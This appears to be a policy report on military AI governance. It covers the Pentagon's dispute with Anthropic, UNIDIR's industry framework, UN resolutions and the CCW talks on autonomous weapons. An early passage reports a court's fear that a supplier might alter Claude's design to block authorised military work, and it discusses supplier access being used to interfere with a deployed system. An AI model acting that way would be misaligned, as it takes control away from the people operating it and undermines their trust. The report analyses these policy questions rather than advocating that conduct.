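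Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the Defense Department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

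The department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, it invoked a rarely used law on supply chain security, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment noted. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth made a separate designation under another law, so the company had to fight in two courts.

A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation in March and set it aside in August, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the Pentagon from doing work it considered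 authorised.

Anthropic has asked the Washington court to reconsider, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

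Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain about what the system will do. This objection is stronger against changes a supplier makes during an operation than against limits in a contract, which a commander can read beforehand. Anthropic's two limits were in its contract, but the appeals court was concerned that the company might also alter the model.

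UNIDIR's framework would probably not have prevented this dispute. A company that asks only for compliance with existing law could accept "any lawful use", and governments have not agreed to prohibit autonomous weapons. If UNIDIR advised companies to refuse certain uses, one that followed this advice could end up in Anthropic's position.

The Washington ruling also complicates any guideline on support after deployment. The access that lets a supplier monitor a system and correct its errors could also let the supplier interfere with it. UNIDIR could advise companies to tell customers what access they keep and to announce changes before making them. This would make interference easier to detect, though it would not remove customers' fear of it.

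One company's refusal has limited effect if its competitors accept the work. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made deals with AI companies other than Anthropic that appear to give it more control over their models. It also notes that Palantir took over the Project Maven contract after Google left in 2018 following protests by thousands of Google employees. Anthropic's refusal did cause the Pentagon some trouble. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

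### Do voluntary rules have any force?

Critics of voluntary rules point to companies' record. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with the peace organisation PAX, reports as a main finding that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines. A company that drops limits it set for itself could just as easily drop UNIDIR's. The Irish Times opinion article *Should decisions about whether AI can be used in war be left* (2026) welcomed Anthropic's stance but argued that individual companies should not decide such limits. Toh and Mullins report that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also objected to leaving military rules "in the hands of one private company", although he was defending the military's freedom to set them.

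Companies may also weaken rules that they help to write. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that their technical advice can turn into undue influence over policies and standards. Governments insist that they alone will make the decisions, but officials who know much less than the companies may adopt the companies' views. The warning is about international talks on military AI in general, but it also applies to UNIDIR's framework, since companies are contributing to the text and some contributors are anonymous.

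Bruun and Goussac worry about governments relying too much on industry. They found few references to humanitarian law on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Palantir, Anduril, Helsing, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. This suggests that few of these companies see expertise in that law as a selling point, though some may employ expert lawyers without advertising it. Bruun and Goussac also argue that engineers can't build compliance into a product, because compliance depends on who uses the system and where.

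UNIDIR's researchers defend a mix of binding and voluntary measures. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) place soft law alongside treaties and national laws as a way to govern military AI, and describe it as measures that shape behaviour without strict legal mandates or enforcement. Geiss likewise describes the framework as practical and voluntary.

Governments could make a guideline binding on a supplier by copying it into a contract. The army in the illustration could refuse to pay until it has seen the error rates at each threshold. Bruun and Goussac want governments to use contracts in much the same way, so their criticism is compatible with UNIDIR's plan as long as governments check what suppliers tell them.

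Shared technical standards could have a similar effect, because a company that sells to several countries would rather pass one set of tests than a different set for each. SIPRI (2026) is working on recommendations for turning legal commitments into norms, standards and guidance for industry. In September it held a closed meeting on the subject with officials, companies and UNIDIR. If the two institutes' guidance conflicts, companies could follow whichever is less strict.

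Voluntary rules can also lead to laws. In 2017, six years after the Guiding Principles, France required its largest companies to draw up plans to prevent human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. But such laws take years and need a government willing to pass them.

The case for the framework is strongest when customers want careful suppliers but do not know what to require of them, and weakest when customers want fewer limits. Contracts can remove restrictions as well as impose them. In 2026, the Pentagon used its contract terms to demand that Anthropic give up two of its restrictions. UNIDIR cannot change the power customers have over suppliers, but it can make it harder for companies to adopt the framework in name only. It could require companies that claim to follow the framework to publish which guidelines they apply and let buyers inspect their test results.

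## What has the UN General Assembly decided on military AI?

All 193 UN members can vote on military AI in the General Assembly, and so far they have mostly voted to keep discussing it. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2024 and a second in December 2025. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. Another resolution from 2025 deals with AI in the command of nuclear weapons. UNIDIR supplies research and holds events around these talks but does not vote on the texts.

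### The first resolution and the Secretary-General's report

In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea, which had begun the REAIM summits the year before, brought military AI to the First Committee. This led to resolution 79/239, which is based on the idea of "responsible application". According to the text in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, this includes AI that is "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and that armed forces use in compliance with international law.

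The resolution covers the whole life of a military AI system, from the stage before design through testing, sale and use to decommissioning, so on paper it covers the same design choices as UNIDIR's Industry Framework. But it excludes civilian AI, which is hard to separate from military AI. On a natural reading, the resolution applies to a general-purpose model such as Claude only once somebody puts it to military use, after the developer has made many of the important decisions.

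The Secretary-General published his report on governments' views in June 2025. Russia had voted against the resolution but still sent him a detailed account of its position. The Secretary-General cannot turn such a report into rules, so governments had to decide what to do with it.

### The 2025 vote

The Netherlands and South Korea returned to the First Committee that autumn and proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Dutch delegate described a gradual approach that would suit both states ready to move quickly and those still working out a national position. The sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. By then 63 states had co-sponsored the draft.

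The committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly then adopted it as resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions. UNODA dates the adoption to 1 December 2025, though some secondary accounts give 5 December, apparently by mistake.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists five votes against, from Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, and five abstentions, from Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia. China is on neither list, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. The First Committee put 49 of its 63 proposals to a recorded vote that year, so the need for a vote was not unusual.

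The United States changed its position the most. It had voted for the 2024 resolution, but in 2025, under President Trump, it said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Klare connects this to Trump's view of AI as a race that the United States should win.

Resolution 80/58 set up a three-day meeting that governments could choose not to attend, which is far from a governance regime. But the United States objected to where the process might lead, and the sponsors had deliberately left that open. A government that wants no UN rules on AI has some reason to object at the first step, though it will have less influence over the direction of the talks if it stays out of them.

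### What Russia, Belarus and Iran objected to

Russia's complaints were more detailed, and its delegate listed eight paragraphs that Russia would oppose separately. Its main complaint was that "responsible use" is a Western concept with criteria unknown to international humanitarian law. Russia is right that "trustworthy" is not a term from that law. But the 2024 definition also requires compliance with international law, so the new criteria add to existing duties rather than replace them.

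The Russian delegate also thought the draft exaggerated the risks of military AI. Russia believes AI can make weapons more effective and reduce errors and miscalculations. UNIDIR's road map makes a similar point about possible benefits for civilians, but it gives the risks much more weight than Russia did. Russia also objected to applying human rights law to military AI, to the role the draft gave companies and civil society, and to its support for meetings such as REAIM, which Russia considers not inclusive.

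Finally, the delegate said that governments could hold the same discussion in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost, and that the draft did not specify how the exchanges would work or who would approve a final report. He warned of a repeat of the May 2025 consultations in New York, held under a separate resolution on autonomous weapons, where he said a limited number of states had restated familiar positions.

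All UN members belong to the Disarmament Commission, but it works by consensus, so Russia or any other state could block a conclusion there. The sponsors avoided the need for approval by having UN staff at UNODA write a factual summary. Russia could not veto the summary, but no government had to accept anything in it.

UN Transcripts records different reasons for two of the abstentions. Belarus said the text lacked clear definitions and ignored the differences between fields such as conventional and chemical weapons. It preferred existing bodies, including the CCW talks. A general discussion does risk staying vague, but many of the systems that worry governments, such as decision-support software, fit poorly into bodies that deal with one type of weapon.

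Iran argued that states don't understand the effects of AI well enough to declare that international law, including humanitarian law, fully applies to it. It wanted a comprehensive study first. This position is riskier than Russia's because a state could use it to claim that the law does not restrain its AI systems until the study is finished. Less than four months later, US forces were using AI to help choose targets in Iran, a situation in which a country would presumably want humanitarian law to apply in full.

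Iran also defended the right of all states to develop and use new technologies, and said a few countries must not monopolise them. It considered "responsible application" selective and restrictive. The concern is understandable, because a country that exports AI could decide which buyers count as responsible and refuse to supply the others.

### What the Assembly can and cannot make governments do

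Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations to governments on a subject like this, but it can give binding instructions to UN staff and decide how to spend the UN's budget. The Assembly did both in Resolution 80/58, urging states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI at national, regional and global levels, and deciding that the exchanges would take place with UNODA's support.

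The resolution required UNODA to hold the meeting but did not bind states. A government that voted for it would have broken no rule if its army had bought an untested targeting system the next day. The United States was also free to vote against the exchanges and then not attend them.

No country has a veto in the Assembly, and abstentions do not count towards the result, so the resolution could pass even though the United States and Russia voted against it. A large majority is therefore weak evidence that the countries with the most advanced military AI will change what they do.

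Resolutions can have indirect effects. The Assembly can start negotiations on a treaty, which then binds the states that join it. Repeated resolutions can also help show that governments accept something as law. But in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a series of Assembly resolutions against the weapons did not establish a legal ban, partly because many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained.

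The same difficulty would arise with military AI. The general resolution has very wide support, but it contains little that a court could enforce. A more specific demand by the Assembly, about nuclear weapons, received about 50 fewer votes.

### AI in nuclear command and control

The Assembly made that demand in resolution 80/23, which it adopted at the same meeting as 80/58. The resolution covers the systems leaders use to receive information about nuclear weapons, communicate with their forces and give orders. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of these systems, including any that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The First Committee had approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

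"Demands" is about the strongest verb the Assembly uses, but the resolution is not binding. Six of the nine states that voted against it have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel (which has never confirmed that it has them), North Korea, Russia and the United States. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan, the remaining nuclear-armed states, did not vote against it.

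Britain and France had not opposed the general resolution on military AI, so their objection was narrower than the American or Russian one. Some nuclear-armed states that voted against 80/23 may accept human control over launching nuclear weapons as a policy but refuse to let other countries make demands about their most secret systems. The resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons may also have reduced support.

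The wording goes further than Guterres's proposed pledge on launch decisions, because human oversight of a whole system could include checking the data and software behind a warning before it reaches a president. Klare notes that experts fear false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch, and such checks might catch it. But a government could claim to meet the demand just by assigning an officer to watch a screen.

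*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by the Indian policy institute Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk. Its main limits, in the institute's view, are rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. The vote supports this view, since most of the states that would have to change their systems did not vote for the resolution.

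### The informal exchanges of June 2026

The Assembly had opened the three-day meeting in Geneva to all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, academia, industry and civil society. This was wider access than Russia wanted, and it let governments hear from people who build military AI and people who want to restrict it.

The United States did not attend, so when the Maven Smart System came up, no American officials were there to explain how much time officers had to check its recommendations during the war with Iran. Other governments had to rely mainly on press reports and outside experts.

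Many participants shared governments' earlier written concerns about faster decisions and unintended escalation, but they disagreed about what to do. Klare reports that proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to sharing information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.

These proposals would have different effects on a system like Maven. A ban on AI in targeting would outlaw it. A voluntary pledge might change nothing, because the Pentagon could say that officers, not software, decide whom to kill. Exchanges of information would restrict nobody, but governments could use them to learn about failures in systems similar to their own if armed forces were willing to admit mistakes.

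Russia attended despite having voted against the meeting, and Klare described its representative as "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". Participants reached no consensus on what to do, but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, suggested that governments spend the next few months thinking about follow-up steps for the Assembly to discuss in the autumn.

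Agreeing to meet again was a reasonable outcome, because three days was very little time for states that had only recently begun to discuss the subject together at the UN. Most of them had also not sent the Secretary-General their views. The absence of the United States was a more serious problem, and more meetings alone will not solve it.

Resolution 80/58 required UNODA to give the First Committee a written summary of the exchanges for its 2026 session. In a factual summary, UNODA could report that some states proposed a ban and others rejected it, but could not choose between them. The next decision was therefore left to the First Committee, which met in New York that October.

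### The vote of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee approved the third Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour, according to South Korea's foreign ministry. Nguyen (2026) reported the result in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website. The vote was separate from the launch of UNIDIR's Forum, which was planned for eight days earlier.

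Five more states voted in favour than in the committee a year earlier. The increase could have come entirely from the 17 UN members that did not take part in the 2025 committee vote, so it is not evidence that any opponent changed its position. At most 22 states opposed the 2026 text, abstained or stayed away, but the number in favour is not enough to tell whether the United States and Russia were among them.

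The main new element was the structured dialogue on responsible military use of AI. It follows from the June meeting, where participants wanted further talks, and from the sponsors' step-by-step approach. The Assembly first asked for written views, then for a short meeting, and the committee has now backed a more organised discussion. The dialogue is not a negotiation, so governments can take part without agreeing to accept a treaty, or even a political declaration, at the end.

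How much the dialogue could achieve depends partly on the procedural questions Russia raised in 2025. If it has a chair, a fixed agenda and several sessions, governments could work through one problem at a time, such as how to test decision-support systems or what to report after an accident. If all participants have to approve its conclusions, one opponent could remove most of their content. If UNODA again writes a summary on its own authority, the summary may be fuller but won't bind anyone. The dialogue will be worth much less if the United States stays away again.

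Each of the three resolutions has gone slightly further than the last, which makes the American warning about a path towards global governance look a little more plausible. But after two years the process has produced no agreed limit on how armies may use AI. Governments that want binding rules have more reason to complain that it is slow than the United States has to fear its results.

Nguyen calls the military AI text the first and only UN resolution of its kind. That is fair if "its kind" means resolutions about military AI in general, but resolution 80/23 also concerns a military use of AI, and the Assembly deals with autonomous weapons in a separate text.

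The article also says that the United Nations "has adopted" the resolution, although the vote it describes was in the First Committee. The full Assembly votes separately, but resolutions rarely fail there because the same states vote both times. In 2025 the number in favour changed by one between the two votes. The Assembly had begun voting on the committee's 2026 texts by 3 December, when it adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology.

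### China and the developing countries

The Chinese resolution is more about access to technology than limits on its use. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed its adoption and said the technology gap between rich and poor countries was growing as AI advanced. He criticised the misuse of export controls and warned against a technological "iron curtain", according to the Xinhua report *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026). The Assembly has now adopted the resolution four times.

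China has its own interest in this, because American export controls restrict its purchases of advanced chips. Developing countries also have reason to be concerned. If a few exporters control the chips and models, they can shape what other countries' hospitals and armies are able to buy. A resolution on peaceful uses does not settle the question of military use, because the same chip can run a medical model or a targeting system. A government that demands open access to chips for medicine also makes targeting systems easier to obtain.

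Russia made a similar appeal in November 2026 in the Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. Its draft on AI governance left out military uses. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. The United States and the European Union objected to the text. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said its supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations.

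This vote is separate from the one on military AI, which took place in a different committee four weeks earlier and had more than twice as many supporters. Russia accepted a clause in its civilian draft that calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, although it had objected to human rights language in the military draft a year earlier. Russia could argue that humanitarian law is the proper law for war, but that would not cover armies' use of AI in peacetime.

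Developing countries did not vote as a bloc behind China or Russia. The Group of 77, their main coalition at the UN, has more than 130 members. Only 26 UN members did not vote for resolution 80/58, so more than 100 of the group must have supported it. Developing countries were also on both sides of the smaller disagreements. Burundi voted against the resolution, and Argentina, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained alongside Iran.

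Many governments evidently see no conflict between the texts. Since 171 states supported the military resolution in October and 79 supported Russia's civilian draft in November, at least 57 of the UN's 193 members must have voted for both. A country can want both rules for military AI and easier access to civilian AI. The Dutch and South Korean sponsors could therefore keep their majority by including training and technical help in the dialogue, so that it does not look like a list of restrictions written by the countries that already have the technology.

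The Netherlands has tried to avoid that impression. Its 2025 statement to the First Committee, *UNGA 1C80* (Kingdom of the Netherlands), said that AI can protect civilians and prevent wars in the right hands and do the opposite in the wrong ones. It does not answer Iran's question of who decides which hands are right.

### UNIDIR's part

UNIDIR has no formal power in this process. The paragraphs of resolution 80/58 that set up the informal exchanges assign UNODA to support and summarise them, and do not mention UNIDIR.

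The institute's contribution comes earlier and is harder to measure. It has written its briefing note for governments and its own submission to the Secretary-General. It also organises side events in New York while the First Committee is in session (UNIDIR, 2024). These discussions take place outside the committee's formal meetings and have no power to make decisions, but they give diplomats from small missions a chance to ask a specialist about a draft before voting on it.

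UNIDIR's researchers can claim that governments are moving in the direction they recommended, since a structured dialogue could begin the UN process that they put first in their road map. UNIDIR may have helped make the idea familiar, but it may not be the reason governments adopted it. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced their first resolution well before the road map appeared, and participants in the June exchanges also wanted more talks.

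The centre launched six months after the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, so the 2026 text is the first of the three that could have taken account of it as a working body. The keywords for Nguyen's article include UNIDIR, "structured dialogue" and the REAIM summit. This hints at a connection but does not establish that the resolution names the institute or gives the centre a task.

A formal role in the dialogue would help UNIDIR, because governments might ask it to prepare background papers and donors would have a clearer reason to pay for them. But UNIDIR relies on being acceptable to all sides. Russia has already objected to the ideas behind the Dutch and South Korean texts, and the United States has objected to the process itself. If UNIDIR became closely identified with the dialogue, it could find it harder to bring Russian and American officials into its other discussions.

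## What part does UNIDIR play in the talks on autonomous weapons?

UNIDIR advises the countries negotiating on autonomous weapons. The 128 countries that have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) make the decisions, and any one of them can block a result. In November 2026, after more than ten years of talks, these countries agreed to draw up an international instrument on such weapons within two years, but left open whether it would be binding. UNIDIR's research could help them with technical and legal details.

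### How the CCW works

The CCW dates from 1981. It is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and explosive remnants of war.

Since 2017 a group of governmental experts has led the work on autonomous weapons. Its members are national delegations of diplomats, lawyers and military officers. Observers such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) can speak but cannot take part in decisions. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for ten days a year, with informal consultations in between.

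Under the consensus rule, a proposal passes only if no party objects, so one country can block a treaty that 127 others want. The rule keeps the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel in the talks and ensures that any agreement has their support. South Africa and India both cited the presence of major military powers or of states with different security interests as a reason to stay with the CCW. But the rule also gives an objector great bargaining power, especially on the last night of a conference, when the alternative is to end without an agreement.

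### The rolling text

In 2024, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text", a document of possible elements of an agreement that he revised as delegations commented. Its five parts covered what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, how international humanitarian law applies, what to prohibit or regulate, other measures to help armed forces obey the law, and who is accountable. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could reopen a paragraph that everyone had provisionally accepted.

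The approach has two tiers. The first prohibits weapons that armed forces cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law, and the second puts limits on all the others. A drone released over a town to attack anyone carrying a long metal object would belong in the first tier, because it cannot distinguish a rifle from a crutch. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably belong in the second. Its crew could use it lawfully, but they might have to limit where and when it operates and be able to switch it off.

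Most cases are less clear, and governments have not agreed where the line falls. They also disagreed about which weapons the text should cover, as Bruun and colleagues describe. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal". Most others wanted to delete it, because a weapon that destroys a radar station or injures people without killing them could escape the rules. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, partly to exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain thought "select" was enough. The December 2025 version used the narrower wording, with all three verbs.

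The hardest argument was about human control. In 2025 most states supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which allows the amount of control to vary with the situation. For example, an officer who sends a tank-hunting drone over an empty plain for ten minutes knows roughly what it will find, but if she sends it over farms and roads for six hours, she doesn't know and may need a way to check each target.

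The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called it a "monumental result", according to United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. For the first time, the parties had agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon and on a statement that armed forces need "control and human judgment" to comply with the law. The change in word order may matter, because a government could now read "human" as applying to judgment but not to control.

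Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the same report as "significantly watered down". Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway also regretted the absence of a requirement for a human to authorise important changes to a system's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted the absence of legal reviews after a system has been modified. Austria blamed a few delegations for introducing fundamental changes at the last minute.

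These omissions are serious because an officer who cannot predict what a drone will attack cannot judge beforehand whether the attack is lawful. The final report partly covers this, since according to in den Bosch it requires users to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. It does not cover cases where software changes its own target list after the officer has made that judgment.

### Pressure for a treaty

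Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly has adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons, all sponsored by Austria and other states. The first, resolution 78/241 of December 2023, affirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons. It passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026).

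The second, resolution 79/62 of 2024, led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. About half of the UN's members took part (96 states), though Russia later dismissed the consultations as a limited number of states repeating themselves. Participants could discuss subjects that receive little attention in the CCW, such as police use of autonomous weapons and the spread of these weapons to armed groups.

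The third, resolution 80/57, passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The Assembly was mostly waiting for the experts in Geneva to finish, and it called on CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, and China abstained. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. After the earlier committee vote, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots found the text disappointing because it neither started negotiations nor scheduled further consultations (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

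In August 2026, days before the experts' last session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed a joint appeal for a binding treaty. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) carried their warning: "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Austria, Panama and Cuba all cited the appeal at the September meeting, where the ICRC asked for two prohibitions that had been dropped from the experts' report, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those that are unpredictable. The first would go further than the two-tier approach, because it would outlaw a weapon that targets soldiers even if it never mistook a civilian for one.

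Neither Guterres nor the ICRC has a vote in the CCW, but support for negotiations was growing among its parties. In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026 the number had risen to 66, just over half of all parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

### The case for existing law

Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. Its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that humans must keep control but wants each state to decide how. The United States has argued that control and judgment are good ways to comply with the law but not legal requirements in themselves. In September it asked for more work on how existing rules apply. India did not rule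 out a future instrument but warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research.

This is partly right. An army that released the drone over the town would already be breaking humanitarian law, which forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. A new treaty would mainly make that prohibition more explicit.

Existing law helps much less with the tank-hunting drone. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think the law already implies a duty of human control, and the United States does not. Two governments can therefore agree that existing law is sufficient but disagree about whether the same six-hour mission is legal. A treaty could limit the mission's duration or area, or at least require the officer to show that she could foresee the targets. If each state decides for itself, as Russia prefers, other states have no common standard to cite when they object.

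Singapore made the more practical objection that a binding treaty, which it called the gold standard for many states, would hardly be effective if the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. This is a good reason to try hard for their agreement, but a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because a treaty among other states could still bind those states' armed forces and reduce the number of customers for such weapons.

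### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with delegates from more than 120 states. In a video message, Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's objections to the rules of procedure then forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Farge's (2026) Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*.

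About 100 countries quickly supported binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a similar figure for midweek. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

The most detailed account of the drafting comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the wire services confirm the outcome and the dispute over the word "negotiate". The central sentence became weaker in stages:

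| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. He says they weakened the text together during the week, but Russia held out on the last night. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would let him accept any negotiations. The United States was more flexible about procedure. In September it had asked for a mandate of several years, more meeting time and subgroups on legal and technical questions, though it did not want binding rules.

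The word "negotiate" may have mattered less than it seemed, because Russia could have blocked the resulting treaty even with that word in the mandate. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" probably mattered more, because the two-tier approach was the majority's main gain from three years of work. The conference president, Julien Thoeni of Switzerland, does not regard that approach as lost. He told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that the next stage should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation.

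The parties made progress in one respect, by changing the experts' task from listing elements of an instrument to producing the instrument. But an instrument can be a political declaration, which no court could enforce. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right.

The expert group will continue until 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Opponents of a binding instrument will therefore have at least two chances to object, first in the group and then when the parties consider its work.

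The majority could also leave the CCW. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions outside the UN, and the General Assembly could start talks by majority vote. Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a new process, and Løvold thinks serious limits will now have to come from elsewhere. But in September, strong supporters of a treaty such as Brazil and Ireland still wanted to negotiate it in the CCW. Their patience will depend on whether the group makes progress in its first year.

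### What UNIDIR can contribute

UNIDIR can assist the talks with papers, briefings and advice to delegations that ask for it. It has no vote in the CCW and does not run the meetings, since UNODA provides the support staff.

Outsiders can also comment on drafts. In January 2026, for example, in den Bosch held an online briefing on his latest changes for international organisations, civil society groups and states that had not joined the convention (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

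UNIDIR should be able to contribute more over the next two years than it could on the last night of the talks in Geneva. In September France listed questions that still needed expert work: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on what a system may change about its own mission, testing, and how accountability works in practice. UNIDIR's strategy guidelines already cover testing and legal reviews, though mainly from the point of view of a ministry buying a product. The United States proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's policy portal and lexicon could help small delegations prepare for this exchange.

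Suppose the experts discuss a rule that a human must approve any change to a drone's targets. An engineer might point out that the software updates its identification of objects many times a second. UNIDIR could publish a paper that distinguishes these updates from a decision to attack a new type of vehicle, and include wording that covers only the decision. Russia could still reject the rule, but it could no longer argue that the rule was technically confused.

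Robin Geiss publicly called for a binding agreement less than a month before the conference, so Russian or American delegates may treat UNIDIR's technical advice as advocacy. Its papers will therefore be more useful if they also present the strongest case for relying on existing law.

The centre's remit is much wider than autonomous weapons, which is useful because one operation can involve several kinds of software. A decision-support system may recommend an area to search, an officer may approve it within seconds, and an autonomous drone may then select a target there. The CCW group is concerned mainly with the drone. The centre can study the whole sequence, including whether the officer had enough information to set the drone's limits. But the centre's team is small, and each additional subject leaves less time for the talks in Geneva.

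### Does the wider debate draw effort away from a treaty?

A government that dislikes the idea of a treaty could support talks on "responsible" military AI instead, and tell its critics that it is dealing with the problem. Diplomats' time is also limited. In September, Panama, which wants a treaty, suggested that the CCW group meet for no more than five days a year if it was only going to repeat itself, partly because Geneva's disarmament calendar was already full. The "structured dialogue" on military AI that the First Committee approved in October will add to that calendar.

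In replies to the Secretary-General in 2025, some governments raised a related worry that initiatives outside the UN, such as the REAIM summits, could fragment the debate and undermine more inclusive talks. South Korea, a sponsor of both REAIM and the military AI resolutions, warned in September 2026 against fragmenting the work on autonomous weapons. After the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch criticized the weak mandate and the delay, not the wider debate.

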